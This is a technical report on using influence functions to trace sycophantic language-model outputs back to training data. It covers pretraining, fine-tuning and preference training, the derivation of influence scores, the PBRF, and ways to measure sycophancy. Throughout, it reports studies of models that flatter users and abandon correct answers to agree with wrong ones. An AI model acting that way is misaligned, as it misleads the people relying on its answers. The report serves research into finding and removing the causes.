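# Tracing sycophantic language-model outputs to training data with influence functions

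## Sycophancy, the stages of training, and what attribution asks

Sycophancy in a language model is the tendency to flatter users and to agree with them when they are wrong. Training-data attribution estimates how much each example in a model's training data contributed to something the trained model does. Researchers can use it to look for the documents, model answers and human judgements that led to a sycophantic reply, such as "You're right, I apologise" to a user who is wrong. Developers could then remove or rewrite that data before training the next model, rather than correct a finished one. The best-known attribution method is the influence function, a technique from robust statistics.

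### Agreement, flattery and social sycophancy

Researchers use the word sycophancy for several behaviours. One is sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives up a correct answer, or endorses a false claim, because the user holds a different view. For example, a model correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia, the user writes "No, it's Sydney", and the model apologises and says Sydney. If the model had never learned the capital, saying Sydney would show ignorance rather than sycophancy. To exclude such cases, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, kept only questions that a model answered correctly when the prompt contained no opinion from the user.

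Flattery is unwarranted praise of the user or the user's work, such as telling someone who submits a limerick with a missing line that it is the work of a rare talent. Flattery and agreement can each occur without the other. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) count praise as excessive when it is more than the quality of the contribution and the user's expected ability warrant, so congratulations on solving 5+5 suit a child but not a professor of mathematics. By that standard, they found excessive praise in 15.1% of replies from GPT-5.4, 12.0% from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Rates varied widely by subject, and Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning but 0.3% of replies about chemistry. Where praise becomes excessive is a matter of judgement, and two experienced schoolteachers who labelled the replies agreed only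 moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Social sycophancy means protecting the user's self-image, such as by validating their feelings or accepting a doubtful premise. In one example, a user writes that their sister forgot their birthday and asks how to make her regret it. The model calls the hurt completely understandable and suggests ways to keep a distance, without asking whether revenge is a good idea. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, took the idea from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who used "face" for the self-image that a person tries to maintain around others. They compared eight models with people answering the same requests for personal advice. The models offered emotional validation in 76% of replies, compared with 22% for people, and accepted the user's framing in 90%, compared with 60% for people. Cheng and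 colleagues regard agreement with a stated falsehood as a special case of face-saving, but the two have to be measured differently, because advice can't be checked against a correct answer.

Models also appear to represent some of these behaviours separately. Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) averaged the activations over replies that showed a behaviour, subtracted the average over replies that did not, and treated the difference as the direction in which the model encodes the behaviour. The directions for praise and sycophantic agreement were nearly at right angles at every layer, with a cosine similarity below 0.2 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). Adding the agreement direction to the activations while the model was answering increased sycophantic agreement with little change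 in praise, and adding the praise direction did the reverse. They found this in Qwen3-30B and two smaller models.

That experiment left out social sycophancy, and results differ between models. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) splits agreement itself into yielding on facts and yielding on opinions. The two directions nearly coincided in Gemma 3 12B (cosine 0.84) but were nearly orthogonal in Llama 3.1 8B (−0.11). Behaviours that a model represents separately may have come from different data, so its flattery and its agreement may have different sources. This is only an inference, because one dataset of fawning replies could teach both behaviours and still produce two directions.

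### The stages of training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The rest of this report uses three quantities repeatedly.

- The log-probability of a reply is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, which equals the sum of the logarithms for its tokens and comes closer to zero the likelier the reply is.
- The loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on a training example; for ordinary text it is the log-probability of the text with the sign reversed.
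- The gradient is a list with one entry for each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly.

Training repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss on a few examples and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The stages of training differ in the kind of example they use. Most companies keep their training data private, so attribution research relies on the few developers who publish theirs, especially the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the training of the institute's Olmo 3 models from the first stage to the last.

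In pretraining, each example is a document, and the model learns to predict each token from those before it. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages, with academic papers among the other sources. One example might be a travel article that mentions Canberra, and another a forum thread in which one poster backs down before another. Mid-training keeps the same objective but uses a smaller, more selective mix. For Olmo 3, this was 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. A typical example is a problem followed by a worked solution. Ettinger and colleagues also included instructions with answers, so the model was trained on assistant-like text before it was trained as an assistant. A further short stage on long documents completed the base model.

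Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns the base model into an assistant by training it on prompts paired with answers to imitate. For example, the prompt might be "What is the capital of Australia?" and the answer "Canberra." The loss usually counts only the tokens of the answer, which a human need not have written. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that other companies' leading models generated a sizable portion of the SFT data for the open models they studied, and those leading models had already been through preference training. A habit that one company's model learned in preference training could therefore reach another company's model through SFT data.

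Preference optimization uses a prompt with two replies, one chosen and one rejected. A pair that openly taught sycophancy would have a user who is fairly sure that the capital is Sydney, a chosen reply that agrees and a rejected reply that says Canberra. Developers can use such pairs in two ways. The older way is to train a reward model, which gives each reply a score r, so that the probability of a labeller preferring reply y to reply y′ on prompt x comes out as

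P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)),

where σ is the S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model toward replies with high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. With human labels, this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the log-probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. The "preference" in a pair may not be a person's at all. According to Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 125,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs for Olmo 3 7B simply took the chosen reply from a large model and the rejected reply from a small one.

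For the last stage of training, many developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Each example is a prompt with a way to check the result, such as a mathematics problem with its known answer or a programming task with tests. The model writes its own replies during training and receives a reward for those that pass. The published dataset therefore contains no replies, which makes attribution difficult, and Yang and colleagues had to leave this stage out when they scored training data for sycophancy.

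### The usual suspect

Most papers attribute sycophancy to preference training. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues gave dialogue models short user biographies that included views on politics, philosophy or language research, then asked the models to choose between two positions. The models tended to choose the user's side, and Perez and colleagues suggested that flaws in human preference judgements were responsible. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined that hypothesis in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, using five assistants and four tasks that were more realistic. When asked whether it was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%, and Llama 2 had the largest drop.

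Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause in the preference data. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset by 23 features, such as whether a reply was truthful or matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to predict from these features which reply people had preferred. The model predicted the preferred reply in 71.3% of held-out pairs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though no single feature changed the probability of preference by more than about 6%. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred. When they optimized replies against the reward model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. These results establish that the preference data slightly favour agreement, which is consistent with the data causing sycophancy in the finished assistants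 but doesn't prove it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, call the earlier evidence mostly observational and supply the missing mechanism. Let A be 1 if a reply endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it does not, let r be the reward, and let β be the strength of the optimization. For small β, preference training changes the rate of endorsement by approximately

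β · Cov(A, r),

where the covariance is taken over replies from the model as it was before this stage. Agreement therefore grows if agreeing replies earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. The size of the change also depends on p(1 − p), where p is the rate at which the earlier model already agreed. If that model never agreed with a false belief, there is nothing to amplify. So even on the theory most favourable to the usual account, preference training works on a tendency that an earlier stage left behind. How much each stage contributes is now in dispute: Yang and colleagues found SFT checkpoints with at least 92% of the sycophancy scores that followed preference training, whereas Blank and colleagues saw sycophantic agreement in Olmo 3 7B rise from 12% to 32% during DPO.

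### The counterfactual question

Identifying the training stage responsible still leaves millions of candidate examples. Attribution aims to estimate, for each one, how the model's behaviour would differ if that example had been absent or had counted for more. Koh and Liang (2017) brought this approach to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, but only to their pretraining.

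To make the question exact, write θ̂ for the parameters that training produces by minimizing the average loss over n examples. Write f for the chosen measure of sycophancy, say the log-probability of the reply "You're right, it's Sydney". Now give one example z a little extra weight ε:

θ̂(ε) = the parameters that minimize (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ),

where L is the loss. Ordinary training corresponds to ε = 0. Setting ε = −1/n cancels the example's own share of the average and so removes it, which means that "absent" and "counted for more" are settings of the same dial. If f rises as ε rises, the example pushed the model toward sycophancy.

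Under this definition, a training example need not resemble the behaviour. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of retrieving training examples for a query to Olmo 3 7B. A model acting as judge rated the examples found by similarity of activations as more relevant than those found by an established gradient-based method (2.83 against 2.49 out of 5). But one extra training step on the activation-based examples raised the probability of the target reply far less than a step on the gradient-based ones (0.144 against 0.546 on their scale). An attribution method that returned only transcripts of sycophantic assistants could therefore miss most of the cause of sycophancy.

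"Attribution" can also mean finding citations that support what a model has written, whether or not the model trained on them, as *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) points out. Context attribution is closer to the present subject. *ContextCite* (2024) defines it as scoring each part of the prompt for its importance to the response. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) applies a related idea to user suggestions, measuring whether an answer depended on the suggestion and fine-tuning the model to say so. In the Canberra conversation, context attribution would correctly point to the words "No, it's Sydney", since the model would have kept its answer without them. But another model can keep its answer after the same words, and analyzing the prompt can't explain why, because the difference lies in how developers built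 and trained the two models.

In principle, the counterfactual question can be answered by deleting an example, training again and comparing the two models. *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (2025) rates retraining as the most accurate approach but infeasible for large language models. Training Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Testing a thousand pretraining documents one at a time would take that cluster about 153 years and cost $2.75 billion, and a thousand documents are a tiny fraction of the corpus. Retraining a later stage costs less because it can start from the checkpoint just before that stage. Blank and colleagues trained 15 new DPO versions of Olmo 3 7B, each on replies from a different pair of models. That is enough to compare whole datasets, but not to test 260,000 preference pairs separately.

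Measuring the effect of a deletion by retraining also takes many repetitions. Two training runs on identical data differ if their random starting conditions differ, and that difference is usually larger than the effect of one example. Li and colleagues measured the effect of removing individual sequences from a training set of only 1,024, using GPT2-small, a model with 124 million parameters. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained the model once on the full data and once without each of 50 sequences, for a total of 2,550 runs. Testing all 1,024 sequences this way would have taken 51,250 runs. Influence functions avoid the repetition by estimating the effect of each deletion from the gradients of an existing model.

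## How an influence score is derived and what it estimates

An influence score is a derivative, the rate at which the measure f changes as ε moves away from zero. In statistics, Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, used such a derivative to study how small changes in the data affect an estimator, which is any rule that turns data into a number. For example, one extreme observation can change an average by any amount, but it can change a trimmed mean, which discards the extremes, only by a limited amount.

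Early applications were small, such as one from 1980, cited by Koh and Liang, with 24 observations and 10 parameters. Their own paper extended the method to image classifiers and to predictions on single test cases. In one experiment, they deliberately caused errors by deleting 20 of the 24 children under ten from a set of diabetic patients' records. Three of the four remaining children had returned to hospital, and a model trained on the reduced data misjudged many children in the test set. The cause was not clear from the model's coefficients, because 14 of the 127 features had larger ones than the feature for being a child. Influence scores for one misjudged child pointed to the four remaining children, each of whom had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient.

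### The derivation

Write R(θ) for the average loss over the n training examples. The parameters θ̂(ε) minimize R(θ) + ε L(z, θ), and at a minimum the gradient is zero:

∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0.

This holds for every small ε, so the left-hand side does not change as ε changes, and its derivative with respect to ε is also zero. Because the parameters themselves depend on ε, the chain rule gives

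[∇²R(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇²L(z, θ̂(ε))] · dθ̂/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0.

At ε = 0 the second term in the bracket disappears. What remains there is the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Solving for the change in the parameters gives

dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂),

and one more use of the chain rule turns this into the change in the measure:

influence score of z = df/dε = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

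Multiplying the score by −1/n estimates the effect of removing the example, and multiplying it by 1/n estimates the effect of adding a second copy. Koh and Liang also estimate the effect of replacing one example with another by subtracting the original's score from the replacement's and dividing by n. A developer could use these estimates to compare deleting a sycophantic answer with rewriting it.

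In the formula, the example's gradient, ∇L(z, θ̂), measures how strongly the example still pulls on the parameters. This pull is weak if the model already predicts the document well, so even a forum thread full of deference can score close to zero. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. The same pull moves the parameters less in directions where the loss rises steeply, because many other examples constrain them there, than in flatter directions. The gradient of f then picks out the part of the movement that affects sycophancy.

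Koh and Liang showed why the Hessian matters with a model that distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training image of a seven appeared to help the model recognise a given seven, and every image of a one appeared to hurt. When they included it, many of the sevens turned out to be harmful.

### Which way the sign points

Here a positive score means that giving the training example more weight makes the model more sycophantic, so f must increase with sycophancy. According to *Under the Influence* (2026), most recent work instead uses the loss on the query as f. The loss on a sycophantic reply is its negative log-probability, so using it as f reverses the sign of the scores.

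| Quantity whose change the score gives | A positive score means |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of a sycophantic reply | More sycophancy |
| Loss on a sycophantic reply | Less sycophancy |
| Loss on replies or preference pairs chosen to be free of sycophancy | More sycophancy |
| Any of these, when the score is for removing the example | The opposite |

The words "helpful" and "harmful" cause further confusion. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) follows common usage and calls a training example harmful if it raises the loss on a test case. If the test case is a sycophantic reply, the "helpful" examples are those that promote sycophancy. Some researchers put a minus sign in front of the loss to avoid this, as in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020).

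Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, use a validation loss, but their scores do not need to be reversed because their validation set contains preference pairs in which the chosen reply is helpful and not sycophantic. An example with a positive score therefore makes the reward model worse at preferring such replies. However, an example that made the reward model worse at everything would also score positive.

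### A model with one parameter

The formula is easiest to check on a model small enough to retrain by hand. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and agrees with a mistaken user with probability σ(θ), where σ is the S-shaped function from the reward model. Otherwise it corrects the user. It is trained on ten responses, six of which agree with the user. The average loss is lowest when the model agrees 60% of the time, so θ̂ = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. The Hessian is a single number, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

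For an agreeing response, the gradient of the loss is −(1 − 0.6) = −0.4, so the formula gives dθ̂/dε = 0.4/0.24 = 1.67. Removing the response means setting ε to −1/10, so the predicted change in θ is −0.167. Retraining on the other nine responses, five of which agree, gives θ̂ = ln(5/4) = 0.223, so the actual change is −0.182. The table also gives the rate of agreement, which starts at 60%. The predicted rate is computed by taking f = σ(θ).

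| Agreeing responses removed | Predicted change in θ | Real change in θ | Predicted rate of agreement | Real rate of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.167 | −0.182 | 56% | 55.6% |
| 3 | −0.50 | −0.69 | 48% | 42.9% |
| 6 | −1.00 | Falls without limit | 36% | 0% |

The estimate is local because it follows the tangent at ε = 0, and the real curve bends away from that line. When one response out of ten is removed, the error is about 8%, and removing one example from millions is a far smaller step. When three responses are removed, the prediction misses more than a quarter of the real effect. Removing all six agreeing responses leaves no agreement in the training data, but the formula still predicts a model that agrees 36% of the time.

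The error grows because the formula adds up the separate scores, as if each response were removed while all the others stayed in the data. Removing responses also reduces the curvature, so the remaining data constrain θ less. The Hessian is 2.4 when summed over all ten responses and 1.68 when summed over the seven that remain after three are removed. The three removed gradients add up to −1.2, and dividing by 1.68 instead of 2.4 changes the prediction from −0.50 to −0.71, close to the actual −0.69. This correction is a Newton step, and it requires a new Hessian for every group.

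Groups matter for sycophancy because a tendency to agree could easily come from thousands of examples that each contribute a little. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) tested summed scores on logistic regression, a simple classifier that meets the assumptions of the derivation. For each of five datasets, the researchers built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples, and compared the predicted effect of removing each group with the actual effect of retraining without it. The predicted effects were mostly too small, as in the toy case, but the predicted ranking of the groups was almost correct, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99.

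So a summed score may correctly identify which group matters most but poorly estimate how much sycophancy removing that group would prevent. Even the ranking is not guaranteed to be correct in general. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data on which the summed score and the Newton step had opposite signs. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, later proved error bounds that explain when the Newton step is much more accurate, again for models with a well-behaved loss.

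Rewriting an example can be a smaller change than deleting a group, because the dataset stays the same size. In the toy case, a correcting response has dθ̂/dε = −2.5, so turning one agreeing response into a correcting one should change θ by about (−2.5 − 1.67)/10 = −0.417. The actual change is −0.405, because five of the ten responses would then agree.

### What fails in a neural network

Unlike the one-parameter model, a language model has no single loss minimum, its training does not reach a minimum, and its loss does not curve upward in every direction at the point where training stops.

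Large networks usually have many sets of parameters that fit the training data equally well. The toy model does too if we replace θ with the sum of two parameters, a + b, because any pair that adds up to 0.405 minimizes the loss. Raising a and lowering b by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. All four entries of the Hessian are now 0.24, so it is singular, meaning it has no inverse. The formula for the score uses that inverse, so the score is undefined, even though the model behaves exactly as before.

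Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save computing time or avoid overfitting. The derivation assumes that the gradient is zero, which isn't true at such a stopping point. The loss may even curve downward in some directions, which gives the Hessian negative eigenvalues and can reverse the sign of those directions' contribution to the score. Koh and Liang found that the scores can still have some meaning near a minimum. A Newton step from the stopping point splits approximately into two parts. One is the same for every example and reflects unfinished training, and the other depends on the example and matches its influence.

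The usual fix is damping, which adds a small positive number λ to each diagonal entry of the Hessian before inverting it. In a direction where the curvature is h, the inverse then multiplies a gradient by 1/(h + λ) rather than 1/h. This changes little where h is much larger than λ, but where the loss is flat, the multiplier becomes 1/λ instead of infinity. In the two-parameter toy model, damping of 0.01 makes the Hessian invertible and gives a rate of change for a + b of 1.63, close to the original 1.67.

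Too much damping removes most of the Hessian's effect. With λ = 1, the same rate drops to 0.54. In a model with many parameters, large damping also changes the order of the examples, because all directions get nearly the same multiplier and the score approaches a plain comparison of gradients. No value is obviously correct, and *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) points out that tuning such settings is a computational problem in itself, since the direct way to compare them is to retrain. The choice may matter less for some methods. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) varied λ from 0.005 to 0.1 in a small image classifier and found that accuracy stayed nearly constant for its proposed method but was less stable for two simpler ones.

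Damping alone does not remove negative curvature unless λ is large enough to outweigh it. Researchers therefore usually replace H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, G. This matrix treats the network's outputs as if they changed linearly with the parameters, and keeps only the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. For the standard language-modelling loss that curvature is never negative, so G plus damping always has an inverse. If θˢ stands for the parameters at which training stopped, and I for the identity matrix, the score in practice is

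−∇f(θˢ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ).

Even G is far too large to store for a language model, which is why methods such as EK-FAC approximate it.

### The proximal Bregman response function

These repairs make the score computable, but they also change what it estimates. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out the new quantity and named it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let hᵢ(θ) be the network's outputs on training example i. The PBRF is

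θ(ε) = the parameters that minimize (1/n) Σ Dᵢ(hᵢ(θ), hᵢ(θˢ)) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖².

The first term takes the place of the training loss. D is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far a convex function rises above its tangent. If ℓ is the loss written as a function of the outputs, y the new outputs and yˢ the old ones, then

D(y, yˢ) = ℓ(y) − ℓ(yˢ) − ∇ℓ(yˢ)ᵀ(y − yˢ).

D is never negative, and it is zero when the outputs have not changed. For a language model, minimizing D amounts to training the network to reproduce its own current predictions instead of the original text. The second term gives example z extra weight, as before. The third penalizes any change in the parameters, and its λ is the damping.

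At ε = 0, the parameters θˢ minimize this objective however early training stopped, because the model already matches its own predictions. The derivation can therefore restart from a true minimum. At θˢ, the second derivative of the first term is exactly G and the third term adds λI, which gives the damped score above. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that this score is the exact influence for the PBRF, rather than an approximate one for the original training problem. It is an approximation only when used to predict the effect of a finite change, such as a deletion.

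Leave-one-out retraining means training a new model from scratch without the example. The PBRF starts from the finished model, changes the weight of the example, and lets the parameters adjust while keeping the model's other predictions close to what they were. The two agree for the one-parameter model trained to its minimum, with no damping. They differ if training stops early, say at θ = 0.2. If a researcher then removes an agreeing response and resumes training until the loss stops falling, the extra training raises θ to 0.223, making the model more sycophantic even though an example of sycophancy was removed. The PBRF without damping gives a fall in θ of 0.20, and the influence score predicts a fall of 0.18.

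Bae and colleagues divided the gap between influence scores and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. Three are differences between retraining and the PBRF:

- Retraining begins from the original starting point, whereas the PBRF begins from the trained model.
- Damping holds the parameters near their current values.
- Retraining of an unfinished model includes the effects of further training.

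The other two are errors in estimating the PBRF itself. One comes from using a linear approximation, and the other from inverting the matrix only approximately. The experiments measured all five parts on tasks from regression to language modelling, deleting 20 random training examples one at a time. The differences between retraining and the PBRF accounted for most of the gap. In a small two-layer language model, early stopping contributed the most.

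On five networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in test loss ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 for retraining from the original starting point. It ranged from −0.28 to 0.51 for retraining from the trained model, and from 0.81 to 0.99 for the PBRF. These figures come from few deletions, and for one network the rank correlation with the PBRF was only 0.52. Still, they show that a score can estimate the PBRF accurately while being almost useless for predicting the effect of retraining. In the same experiments, removing more examples sharply increased the error from following a tangent, the same failure as in the toy case with three responses.

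Whether the PBRF is a good substitute for retraining depends on the use. Bae and colleagues argue that it suits tasks such as finding mislabelled examples, which don't require the exact result of retraining, and that leaving out the effects of further training is an advantage. But someone tracing a model's sycophancy may want to know how it developed during training. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss changes such as the formation of complex circuits or a reorganisation of the model's internal representations, because the estimate stays close to the final parameters. Suppose a model first learned to recognise deference from a few thousand forum threads, and millions of later documents reinforced this. The threads could score close to zero in the finished model even if a model trained without them would have developed differently.

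Other methods try to stay closer to the training process. *MAGIC* (2025) computes the exact derivative by differentiating through the whole training run, so it doesn't need a minimum or an inverse Hessian. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and Adam, 2025) replaces the inverse with statistics from sampling parameters near the trained ones, which avoids the singular matrix but remains local. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer justification for the ordinary score. It considers the range of models that random starting points and data orders could produce from the same dataset, and shows that influence functions emerge as a limit of differentiating through training, without assuming a convex loss. On this account, it is more natural to predict how a change in the data shifts the distribution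 of sycophancy across many training runs than to predict its level in any single run.

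## Choosing the measure of sycophancy to attribute

An influence score is a derivative, so the measure f must change smoothly with the model's parameters. Whether a reply is sycophantic, however, depends on its meaning. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, built an automated judge that assesses this in two steps. It first assigns the user's claim to one of seven categories, such as valid, invalid or contested. It then places the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flags inappropriate agreement only if the reply fails to challenge a claim that needed correction. The judge matched the majority of human labels on 275 of 299 replies.

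A verdict of this kind has no useful gradient. The judge reads finished text, and a tiny change in the parameters either leaves that text as it was or abruptly replaces one token with another. The rate of sycophantic replies does change smoothly. If J(y) is 1 when reply y is sycophantic and 0 when it is not, the rate for a prompt x is

S(θ) = Σ p(y | x, θ) J(y),

where the sum runs over all possible replies. The gradient of S is the average of J(y) ∇log p(y | x, θ) over replies that the model generates. Estimating it well takes many replies if few of them are sycophantic, and every reply needs a verdict. Researchers therefore usually choose a simpler quantity that should rise and fall with the behaviour. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, call theirs a "differentiable behavioral proxy".

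### Log-probabilities of chosen replies

Take the conversation in which the model has named Canberra and the user answers "No, it's Sydney". Call the conversation x, the agreeing reply "You're right, it's Sydney" yₐ, and the correcting reply "It's Canberra" y_c. The simplest measure is the log-probability of the agreeing reply:

f(θ) = log p(yₐ | x, θ).

For flattery, yₐ could be a reply that praises a bad limerick.

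This measure rises whenever that exact string becomes more likely. Probability could simply shift to it from another agreeing reply, such as "Sorry, Sydney is correct", which would leave the model no more sycophantic than before. Texts about Sydney and conversations in which "You're right" was the correct answer could also get high influence scores.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Concept Influence* of how strongly a single query can favour texts that share its wording. Their query was a model's reply that recommended violent revenge and happened to mention identity checks, privacy and speech laws. They grouped the training examples by topic, using features that a sparse autoencoder (a tool for splitting a model's activations into interpretable parts) had found in another model. The groups with the most influence on the reply concerned legal terms, tax relief and culinary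 experiences, which have little to do with revenge.

*Under the Influence* tested this problem by training small GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that carried a certain fact or grammatical pattern, then checking whether influence scores pointed to those sentences. For facts such as "Paris is the capital of France", 66% of the ten highest-ranked Wikipedia sentences named only one of the two places, and 19% named both. Fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." also ranked highly, partly because the researchers had scaled all gradients to the same length. Such sentences may still be relevant, since a model may learn which answer to give partly from how often a name occurs. But a search for the source of a sycophantic answer like "You're right, it's Sydney" could easily return datelines from Sydney.

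Subtracting the log-probability of the correcting reply removes part of this effect:

f(θ) = log p(yₐ | x, θ) − log p(y_c | x, θ).

Because differentiation is linear, each training example's score is now its score for the agreeing reply minus its score for the correcting one. An article about Australian cities that makes both replies more likely by the same amount scores zero.

The subtraction helps more for some behaviours than for others. *Under the Influence* compared rankings for a correct sentence alone with rankings for the correct sentence minus an incorrect one. The rankings were fairly similar for facts and two grammatical patterns. The subtraction was essential for two other patterns, reflexives ("The boy hurt himself", not "herself") and words such as "anymore" that need a negation. In both, the right word depends on another part of the sentence. Whether a reply is sycophantic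 similarly depends on what the user claimed, so sycophancy may need the subtraction too. For the model trained on the most text, at most 30% of the top ten sentences for reflexives contained the pattern even with the subtraction, whereas an ordinary keyword search found it every time. Keyword search does not have this advantage for sycophancy, because sycophancy has no fixed vocabulary.

The two replies about Australia differ in more than sycophancy, because one contains "Sydney" and the other "Canberra". A web page that wrongly calls Sydney the capital would get a positive score, although it teaches the model a factual error rather than deference. One remedy is to compute the same difference for a neutral prompt, in which the user asks for the capital without offering an opinion, and subtract it from the first. The false web page raises both differences, so its effect roughly cancels out,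 while an example that teaches the model to yield to users should raise only the first.

### Averages over many queries

A set of queries with different subjects and phrasings dilutes the wording of any one of them. Luo and colleagues studied abstention, the habit of declining to answer when there is no reliable answer, with 300 queries and the measure

f(θ) = (1/M) Σ (1/Tⱼ) log p(yⱼ | xⱼ, θ),

where M is the number of queries and Tⱼ is the number of tokens in reply yⱼ. Dividing by Tⱼ keeps long replies from dominating the average. For sycophancy, each yⱼ would be a sycophantic reply, or each term could be a difference between an agreeing and a correcting one.

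Averaging over queries can't remove the effect of wording that all the replies share. One of the abstention queries had the reply "I cannot provide a reliable answer due to insufficient information on this topic." One of the training examples ranked most helpful for abstention was a refusal to give a social security number for Alice from Wonderland, and it also began "I cannot provide". That example is a real case of abstention, but the shared phrase may have contributed to its rank. If every sycophantic reply in a query set opens with "You're right", training texts that contain the phrase will keep an advantage in the ranking however many queries are averaged.

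The prompts matter as much as the replies, because a target built in the wrong context can measure a different behaviour. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) presented Llama-3-8B-Instruct with opposite opinions, such as that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. When the prompt cast the model as a friend in casual conversation, it usually agreed with both opinions on seven topics, with an average agreement rate of 93%. With a neutral prompt, the rate on sycophantic topics was 5%. The model also agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films, but it usually rejected the reverse, so agreement with that statement alone does not show sycophancy. A query set about opinions should therefore include both sides of each question, because texts that merely taught the model to prefer books would raise agreement on one side and lower it on the other.

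A query set also has to separate different kinds of sycophancy. Averaging influence scores over flattery and sycophantic agreement could give a moderate score to a training example that strongly promotes one and has no effect on the other.

Instead of collecting sycophantic replies, a researcher can collect good ones and use the loss on them:

f(θ) = −(1/M) Σ log p(yⱼ | xⱼ, θ), with every yⱼ free of sycophancy.

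Min and colleagues used a related validation loss for a reward model. Good replies are often easier to obtain, but as with that loss, an example that makes the model worse in general also gets a positive score. The measure also depends on which replies the researcher considers good. If all of them contradict the user, an example that teaches the model to confirm true statements could appear to promote sycophancy. The set should therefore include replies to users who are right and to users who are wrong.

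### Concept Influence

All these measures identify sycophancy with particular strings of text; the alternative is to use a direction in the model's activations. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, concept directions for character traits such as sycophancy or "evil". To find one, they ran the model with system prompts that encourage the trait and with others that suppress it, then took the difference between the average activations. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations strengthens the trait. They also used persona vectors to identify fine-tuning data that would give a model an unwanted trait.

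Kowal and colleagues combined such directions with influence functions. Let v be the direction, and let a(x, θ) be the activations at the chosen layer when the model processes the text x. The measure is

f(θ) = v · a(x, θ),

and the score of a training example z, which they call its Concept Influence, is

−∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

This score differs from the ordinary influence score only in the gradient of f. (Kowal and colleagues omit the minus sign, but including it makes a positive score mean more sycophancy, as before.) A researcher still has to supply a text x, such as the Canberra conversation with its agreeing reply. The score estimates how far a training example shifts the model's activations on that text toward sycophancy.

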